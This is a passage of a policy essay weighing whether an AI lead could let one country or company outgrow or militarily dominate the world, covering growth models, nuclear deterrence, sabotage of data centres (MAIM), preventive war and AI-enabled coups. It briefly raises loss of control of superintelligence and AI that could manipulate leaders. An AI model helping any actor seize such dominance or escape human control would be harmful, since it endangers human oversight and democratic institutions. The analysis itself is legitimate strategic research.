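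He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know how hard that would be or whether any country would try.

Current American policy is different. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the government as seeking "global dominance through technology exports". Exports bring in money and may make customers dependent, but they also let foreign engineers study the technology. The report, by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the others. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the council expects AI to widen the gaps between countries and the United States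 to gain the most, while stressing the uncertainty. The United States could export the technology and still increase its share of world output, but it would be much harder for that share to keep growing until other countries' output hardly mattered.

Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how well copying would help other countries keep up with the leader. He argues that reverse-engineering, like leaks and spying, would stay at human speed while the leader's progress became perhaps 100 times faster. If foreign engineers needed a year to take apart a new product and reproduce it, the leader would by then have made a century of progress at the old pace. He also expects fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the research, hardly any human employees would know the secrets, a human spy could not get a job among the AI systems, and stopping those systems from talking would be easier than silencing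 a whole industry of people.

Davidson grants that spying would decline, but thinks technology spreads more through selling and publishing. He also points out that the copiers would have their own AI. Copying starts with more clues than inventing, so he sees no reason AI should speed up copying less than inventing. The argument about leaks has another gap, since a thief who stole the trained model would get the whole AI workforce at once.

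Much of the disagreement is about how capable the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo imagines one country with superintelligence and everyone else months behind, with AI too weak to copy the leader's technology before it is obsolete. Davidson concedes that a six-month lag in the middle of a very rapid takeoff might leave the followers that far behind. But he expects software improvements to run out at some point, after which the followers would have nearly equal AI and the world would still have years of factory-building ahead. Kokotajlo expects the factory-building to overlap with the takeoff, and the leader to use its few months of superiority to hold the others back. Davidson's version seems more likely if a moderate takeoff is followed by a slow industrial expansion, while Kokotajlo's seems more likely if robots can multiply within months.

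### Who could catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower in AI, distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Because the follower benefits from diffusion, it can make the same progress faster than the leader did. A follower 12 months behind would catch up with a stationary leader in six months if it moved twice as fast as the leader had. A leader that keeps moving can keep its lead, but the calendar lag overstates how secure that lead is.

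China is unusually well placed to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. It also reports that China produced more than 35% of the papers in leading research journals in 2022. China received nearly 70% of AI patents in 2024–2025, although patent counts are a poor guide to value.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the 193 countries with no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate face the greatest economic and security risks, and that their position could worsen if AI goes well for its makers. These countries could know how a technology works and still have little reason to adopt it. A robot that costs $40,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a worker earning $60,000, but not one earning $3,000. If the leading country's output grew 18% a year, an otherwise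 identical country that adopted AI ten years later would have about a fifth of the leader's output.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself. In the usual economic view, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, and only the timing is uncertain. Alternatively, the leader's gains could let it restrict what its rivals can do. According to a post about RAND's model, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a country might not need the best AI to become dominant, because winning the race to deploy AI and build infrastructure could be enough. The model has only two blocs, with no alliances or third countries, and is not a calibrated forecast. It therefore cannot show whether the American-led group would hold together, which determines whether that group has more than half of world output.

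### The precedent

Davidson's last objection is that the winning group could itself split. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the world economy. If 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc.

Davidson offers several replies. People stage coups even though they risk falling to the next one. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, because no faction inside it would have an equally strong cause. Members might use AI to make promises they could not break. And if a single country outgrew the rest of the world, its government could stop any part of the economy from splitting off. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most persuasive.

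The reply about government doesn't work for a group of allies, and today only a group of allies could have more than half of world output. The United States produces almost exactly half of the output of the group described above, which has 50.5% of the world total. Its partners would therefore have good reason to worry that it would withhold the technology from them next, and they might insist on sharing it before agreeing to withhold it from others.

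### Resources nobody owns

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that output could rise by a factor of a billion, given the technology to collect the rest and enough raw materials. Whoever controlled most of that energy would dominate economically, regardless of how the Earth's resources were divided.

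Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. Other countries would see what was at stake and try to prevent it. The leading country might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or it might succeed just by arriving first.

Even a proportional division could make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose a country was far enough ahead in technology to produce 90% of world output. Eventually it would run out of things to invent, the others would catch up, and its share of output would fall. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep that share of the resources even after the others caught up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats races for resources in space as one of the main challenges advanced AI would bring, and recommends starting work on a legal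 framework for property claims in space before those races begin.

### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its competitors. By then AI would do nearly all the world's mental work, so the company would control nearly all of it.

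The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, so even spending a trillion dollars a year would be far too slow. The company would need capital that could reproduce itself. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, which would give rivals plenty of time to develop their own AI.

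He later decided that the calculation should start when improvements in AI software run out, because the company would have much better AI by then. In a discussion of the essay, he suggested a lead of six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month. Six doublings would produce only $16 trillion, or 4% of the world total. For the company to succeed, the doublings would have to get much faster during those six months, and on balance he would still bet against it.

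Existing companies could also demand a share of the gains. ASML, for example, could wait six months and deal with the AI company's rival instead. Kokotajlo replies that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, steal its data or lure away its suppliers. Davidson thinks rebuilding what ASML has would still take months, and considers lasting sabotage of rival AI projects the strongest argument in the AI company's favour. A company is better coordinated than a country and can more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. But it would need its government to stand aside while it acquired enough industry to equip an army.

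### Doubts about explosive growth

All of this requires growth to become very fast, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), thinks growth of 30% a year is very unlikely.

His main reason is bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Such productivity made corn cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent. People now spend most of their money on things that are still hard to produce, and progress in producing those things determines how fast the economy grows. Self-driving cars would replace drivers but wouldn't get passengers across town much faster, and large numbers of them might make traffic worse. Research has bottlenecks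 too. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express the idea in a formula. It gives the effect on total output if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

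Here s is the share of the economy that those tasks make up, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. With the two economists' σ of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy, roughly all the mental work that someone could do remotely with a computer, raises output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples.

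Under this formula, if only the United States had such AI, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 28% with σ at 0.3, and to 33% with σ at 0.5. Its share would pass half only if σ were above about 0.73. So even a complete monopoly on mental work might not be enough for national dominance without robots to do physical work.

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed over a similar calculation. Jones thought that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income per person by 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of two-thirds and found that output would quadruple, which would allow a period of very fast growth before bottlenecks slowed it.

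Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads to more tasks and speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of the past, American growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always do, automating the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

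These results depend heavily on the speed of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this a "heroic measurement", and several of their historical findings weaken considerably when they halve ChatGPT's estimates. A deeper problem is that past automation may be a poor guide to machines that could learn any job.

In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find faster growth from combining the two. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate software research completely and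 other sectors by just 5%, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth accelerates because better technology in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The models cannot settle the matter, because each is built on an assumption about how quickly the last human tasks disappear. History does not settle it either. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.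 But those computers left most tasks to people, and AGI might change that.

Davidson had also argued in his 2021 report that growth might rise tenfold again, as it had in the past, from 0.3% to 3%. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on a tiny and uncertain starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In each case, growth has risen by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3% growth, but he agreed to put less weight on his own argument.

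Jones expects political resistance too, since airlines, doctors and public employees would try to protect their positions. But resistance in most countries could help one country dominate. Davidson points out that if a single region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, the others would have to follow, or that region would come to produce most of the world's output.

A country may not need to sustain 30% growth indefinitely to outgrow the rest of the world. Jones finds it more plausible that such growth could last for a limited time, such as a decade. If the United States alone grew at 30% a year for ten years while the rest of the world grew at 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 77%.

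Bottlenecks may matter less for a state that wants to do damage than for one that wants to grow rich. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that faster growth requires automating nearly all the weak links in an economy, whereas an attacker has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking a financial system. A country leading in AI could therefore be dangerous to its rivals long before it outgrew them.

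## Nuclear deterrence and what rivals would do

Some of the countries that a state leading in AI would have to dominate have nuclear weapons. A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, so it could lose every conventional battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. Dominance by military means therefore depends on whether AI could remove that capability, and on what rivals would do while they still had it.

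### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in superintelligence could be enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people in the war, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

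Aschenbrenner expects AI to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of a few years would then be worth decades, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with the Germany of 1939. Aschenbrenner adds that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far better. This stronger claim holds only if the takeoff is very steep or if there is a weapon that works without a new army, such as hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces.

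He suggests several ways around a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of tiny drones might sabotage weapons before anyone could launch them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Neither of his examples from real wars involves nuclear retaliation. One is Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. The other, which he cites for missile defence, is an Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his figures, the defenders stopped 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate about three still get through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

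*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others with new drones, or with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance by making the oceans transparent so that submarines could be found. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Subnuclear dominance would still give a state great power over others, because most countries have no nuclear weapons and many have no ally who would use them on their behalf. The leading state might dictate to much of the world while a few nuclear powers held out.

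James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, doubts that anybody will get a strategic monopoly. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND. It builds on Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. In earlier times, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea deters invasion by itself, and the United States has not managed to turn its far greater wealth and arsenal into leverage over the North Korean weapons programme.

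If Fearon is right, even a country that outgrew the rest of the world economically could not conquer a nuclear power and would struggle to coerce one. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. A weak state fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one that has less at stake.

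To get out of the auction, the leader would need a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons. A first strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons all at once. Thousands of steps must go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival can make a strike harder with decoys. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might prevent a launch for a while, but the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the systems came back. Fearon expects a worried state to cut those systems off from outside networks and to back up its encryption with random codes on paper.

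Missile defence also does not stop nuclear weapons that arrive by other means. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

A defence would have to be nearly perfect to stop every warhead in a large retaliatory strike. Suppose 500 warheads survive a first strike, the rival launches all of them, and the defence stops each one with a probability of 0.99. On average five get through, and the chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%.

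| Warheads launched | Chance of stopping each one | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 500 | 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The table assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. A defence might instead have a 99% chance of stopping everything and a 1% chance of stopping nothing, perhaps because of a single hidden flaw. Five of the 500 warheads would still get through on average, but the chance that none did would be 99%. A real system would fall somewhere between these extremes, and its owner could hardly find out where without fighting a nuclear war.

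A leading state would use both a first strike and missile defence, which Fearon treats as alternatives, and neither would then need to be nearly as effective as it would alone. If a rival had 1,000 warheads, a strike destroyed 99% of them, and the defence had a 0.99 probability of stopping each of the remaining ten, the leader would have a 90% chance of escaping unharmed, but still a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China today, but the prospect of losing one major city is enough to deter it.

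Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that humans cannot judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. People who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks that if one may assume any ability that physics allows, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research at once. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in private to choose a line of attack. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

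In a moderate takeoff, much would depend on how quickly each side could change its forces. New submarines and torpedoes take years to build, but a state can send existing submarines to sea, keep bombers in the air and scatter mobile launchers within days or weeks. The leader would face delays too, because it would have to build sensors, drones and interceptors as well as design them. A six-month takeoff would probably end before either arsenal had changed much, so the leader would have superintelligence but mostly today's equipment. The rival would be in more danger afterwards if the leader could multiply its factories faster than the rival could adapt.

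Fearon does expect AI to cause trouble even if it gives no state a strategic monopoly. AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and the other side would respond by building more weapons or putting them on higher alert. In a crisis, each side might then fear that the other was about to strike first. He also concedes that one side might learn to remove every hostile intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, which could greatly help its conventional forces, at least for a time.

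### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might act before they know whether Fearon is right. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if one state makes a bid for a strategic monopoly, the others will disable its AI project before the bid succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would have reason to act because it would be in danger whether the leader controlled a superintelligence or lost control of one.

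Hendrycks and colleagues describe measures that get steadily more drastic. A state would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. It might eventually bomb the data centres or threaten assets unrelated to AI, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

They argue that a leader could do little to prevent this. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. They conclude that MAIM is already the default and that it only requires governments to recognise their situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

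To keep deterrence stable, each side would have to make clear what it would attack and how, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a general war. Governments should put large data centres far from cities. They would also need to distinguish a dangerous project from one that only serves customers, perhaps by letting an AI inspector examine the site and report only whether it complied with the rules. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences to stay vulnerable to each other.

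The proposal drew much criticism. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, assessed the proposal for RAND.

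Under MAIM, it is hard for a state to know when to act, because it has to judge whether a rival's research is about to go extremely well, whereas a state retaliating for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that there is no definite threshold at which a country becomes supreme by reaching superintelligence a week early. Supremacy depends on the gap in abilities, and China would have little to fear if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's. If the gap widens gradually, the follower has no obvious moment to strike. Acting early may risk a war over a project that would have come to nothing, but if the follower waits, the leader may already be able to protect itself.

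The threat is also less mutual than the name suggests. Karl Mueller of RAND remarks in the Perry World House collection that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's more valuable one. The leader therefore cannot deter sabotage just by threatening to sabotage the follower's project in return. It would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might not believe it.

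Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. A leader that is nine months ahead and loses six months is still three months ahead, but the race is now close. Aschenbrenner considers a close race the most dangerous kind, because neither side can spare time for safety. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that such a large prize for coming first destroys nuclear-style deterrence, since each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats.

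These objections give reason to doubt that MAIM would be stable enough to hold back superintelligence for years, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals would leave the leading state alone. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, and a government may try a cheap attack even if it will probably fail. A state that pulled ahead should expect spying and sabotage, whether or not they were enough to deter it.

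### Preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether a government would go further and start a war. A preventive attack is the use of force now to avoid a worse position later. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version, reaches the same conclusions.

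Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, lists the variables in the later version:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first mover's lead to last. These are nearly the assumptions of the moderate takeoff scenario. So even if war is unlikely overall, it could be much more likely if the scenario starts to come true and leaders notice. Clark thinks a lot depends on whether leaders believe in AGI at all. Deciding whether to brief them is therefore difficult, because a government that understands what is coming can prepare for it but also has more reason to attack.

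The leader would be more likely to attack even though the follower has more to fear, plausibly because a state that already has AGI knows what it is worth and has better weapons to protect it. The follower would be attacking a stronger opponent over something that might not work. If so, a leader may use force to help keep its lead, as Bostrom suggested when he wrote of a leader sabotaging its competitors.

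History gives some support to the low overall estimate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a monopoly on atomic weapons. In the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not do so. However, a government that could tolerate a rival with a few atomic bombs might not tolerate one that was about to become invincible.

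China might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests in the Perry World House collection that Beijing could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then use them more effectively. An attack would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use what a private laboratory had built. Both possibilities make war less likely, but only while China believes it can catch up.

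Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the project, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Protection is expensive and has to cover every weak point. Threats work best against attacks that everyone can trace. No country could bombard American data centres anonymously, but a country that expected its sabotage to remain secret would have little reason to fear punishment.

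RAND's researchers and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about protecting data centres. The RAND paper recommends dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity, because an attacker has less to gain if no single one is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States become more resilient, whatever course AI takes, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of data centres restrains a would-be monopolist, and that fortifying them would look like preparation for a breakout.

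Well-protected data centres can make a surprise attack less attractive once they exist. But while a country is still building them, its rival can see that the chance to attack is disappearing, which is a classic reason for preventive war.

### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States would be making a mistake by racing to build superintelligence, even if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Many who want the United States to race cite that advantage as the reason it cannot afford to come second. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument, and also assume that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival.

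The more powerful superintelligence is, the more dangerous an American project to build it becomes. If it could neutralize their nuclear deterrents, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. If it could defeat every army, losing control of it would be catastrophic. Whoever controlled it could also dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which would endanger the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

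Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways a serious risk of war might be avoided. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its progress secret, which they think the scale of the project makes unlikely. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time for safety. Spying doesn't remove the risk either. If China can steal American research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to use force.

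Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader is unlikely to get a decisive advantage from gradual progress, because the losing states would see the result coming and could interfere or catch up. A takeoff of a few days would give them no time to do either. A moderate takeoff, lasting a year or two, looks dangerous in this analysis because it might leave them enough time to attack but too little to catch up.

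Katzke and Futerman base their proposed solution on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. They think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

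Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even a very weak treaty would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

The result depends on giving the sole winner a payoff of only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would race even if it trusted its rival completely. People who favour a race usually think that winning would be far better than a standoff, so choosing a payoff of 2 assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. The dangers of losing control and losing democracy are reasons to rate victory lower, but they will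 influence only a government that believes they are real.

Another example in the same paper shows how a sensible government could decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, it will build one. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could reduce the 20% risk. If inspections lowered it to 5%, restraint would be safer.

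Their example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also carried a 5% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 14.5%, still below the 20% risk of holding back without an agreement. If the chance of war were 15%, the total would be 23.5%, and the United States would be safer holding back. Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely therefore weakens the case against racing, though nobody knows the figures well enough to settle the question.

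*The Manhattan Trap* makes a good case that a race is dangerous, but "self-defeating" is too strong unless the rival is willing to cooperate. In the trust dilemma the paper describes, a state that expects its rival to race should race too.

Other models leave both possibilities open. RAND has described a study in which the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

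Aschenbrenner believes that an agreement would collapse, at least around the time of superintelligence, because cheating would be too easy and the reward too large. His disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is partly about timing. If inspectors could find a violation within a month and the violator needed two years to win, the other side could respond in time. If the violator needed only three months, inspectors would have to work quickly and the other side would need a response prepared in advance. Large data centres make violations easier to find, as long as superintelligence still requires them.

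### Whether China is racing

An October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues brings many of these arguments together. They see three dangers in an American race for superintelligence: the United States might lose, it might provoke a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI.

There are reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to picture either country fighting a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the risk of war, because many of the world's advanced chips are made there and China and the United States could already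 fight over the island.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing at all. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The American government has also loosened its controls on chip exports to China several times, which would be odd if it were racing China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a contest for lasting dominance. But China could come to believe the story and start racing in response.

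The evidence about public behaviour is of limited use here because countries don't talk about secret projects. It does show that the Chinese government has not yet made the kind of open, national effort that Aschenbrenner expects.

The United States and China now treat advanced AI as a matter for their presidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

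The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

None of these announcements limits what either country may build or lets anyone inspect it, so they do little to create the trust that Katzke and Futerman's solution needs. But they weaken Rendall and colleagues' suggestion that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Taking it seriously makes an agreement more likely, but by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning it also removes one of the safeguards against a preventive attack. Another group of RAND researchers thinks that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off, and that achieving it will take "deliberate and carefully calibrated" diplomacy.

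### What secrecy changes

Rivals cannot sabotage, bomb or ask to inspect a project they do not know about. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide such a project, given the energy, construction and researchers it would need.

If the project hid only its abilities, its rivals would know where the data centres were but not how good the AI inside them had become. They would have targets but wouldn't know how much time was left. Fearing they might already be late, they could act sooner than they would if they could see the leader's progress. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, warns that the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming "even with incomplete information".

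A government could mistakenly conclude from a warning sign that its rival has a secret project close to superintelligence. Suppose a government wonders about this in 1,000 situations, and the rival has such a project in 50 of them. Some warning sign, such as the sudden disappearance of leading researchers from public life, appears in 80% of the cases with a project and 10% of those without. The government will see the sign 40 times when there is a project and 95 times when there isn't, so even after seeing it, the government should put the chance of a project at only about 30%.

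A rival government that suspects a secret project might attack without being sure the project exists. Suppose it puts the chance of a project at 30% and thinks domination would be five times as bad as the war it would start. If it is certain that an attack would work, it should attack whenever the chance of a project is above 20%, so it should attack here. In seven cases out of ten, it would be fighting over a project that did not exist. But if it doesn't know where the project is and gives the attack only a 50% chance of working, the threshold rises to 40%, so it should hold back. Secrecy can therefore make mistaken attacks more likely when the government thinks it knows what to hit, and less likely when it doesn't.

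A government that can't find the project could also hit every large data centre it knows of, or threaten targets unrelated to AI until the rival gave way. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare ordinary commercial AI services, but they can do so only if they can tell which data centres matter.

Secrecy also makes a bargain harder to reach. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's older theory that rational states fight mainly because they have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they can't make promises the other side can trust. A hidden project creates private information almost by definition. To get a better deal, the leader could reveal how far ahead it is, but that would also give its rivals a reason to attack quickly. If it says nothing, they may refuse a deal they would have accepted had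 they known.

Delaney thinks the problem of promises is the more serious of the two. Even if the leader opened its laboratories and offered generous terms, it would soon be strong enough to break its promises. Inspectors could tell China what an American superintelligence could do, but they couldn't guarantee how a future American government would use it.

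## Who inside the state would hold the power

In the moderate takeoff scenario, a state gains the decisive advantage, but a handful of officials or company executives might control the AI, and they could use it against their own country first. Rival governments that doubt an American promise are doubting the people who will be giving orders in Washington a few years from now, and Americans have reason to wonder about those people too.

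### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers to guard borders, collect taxes and put down protests, and these people can refuse, stall or talk to journalists. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence, which might let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking and can run robots. Such AI was far beyond anything available when they wrote.

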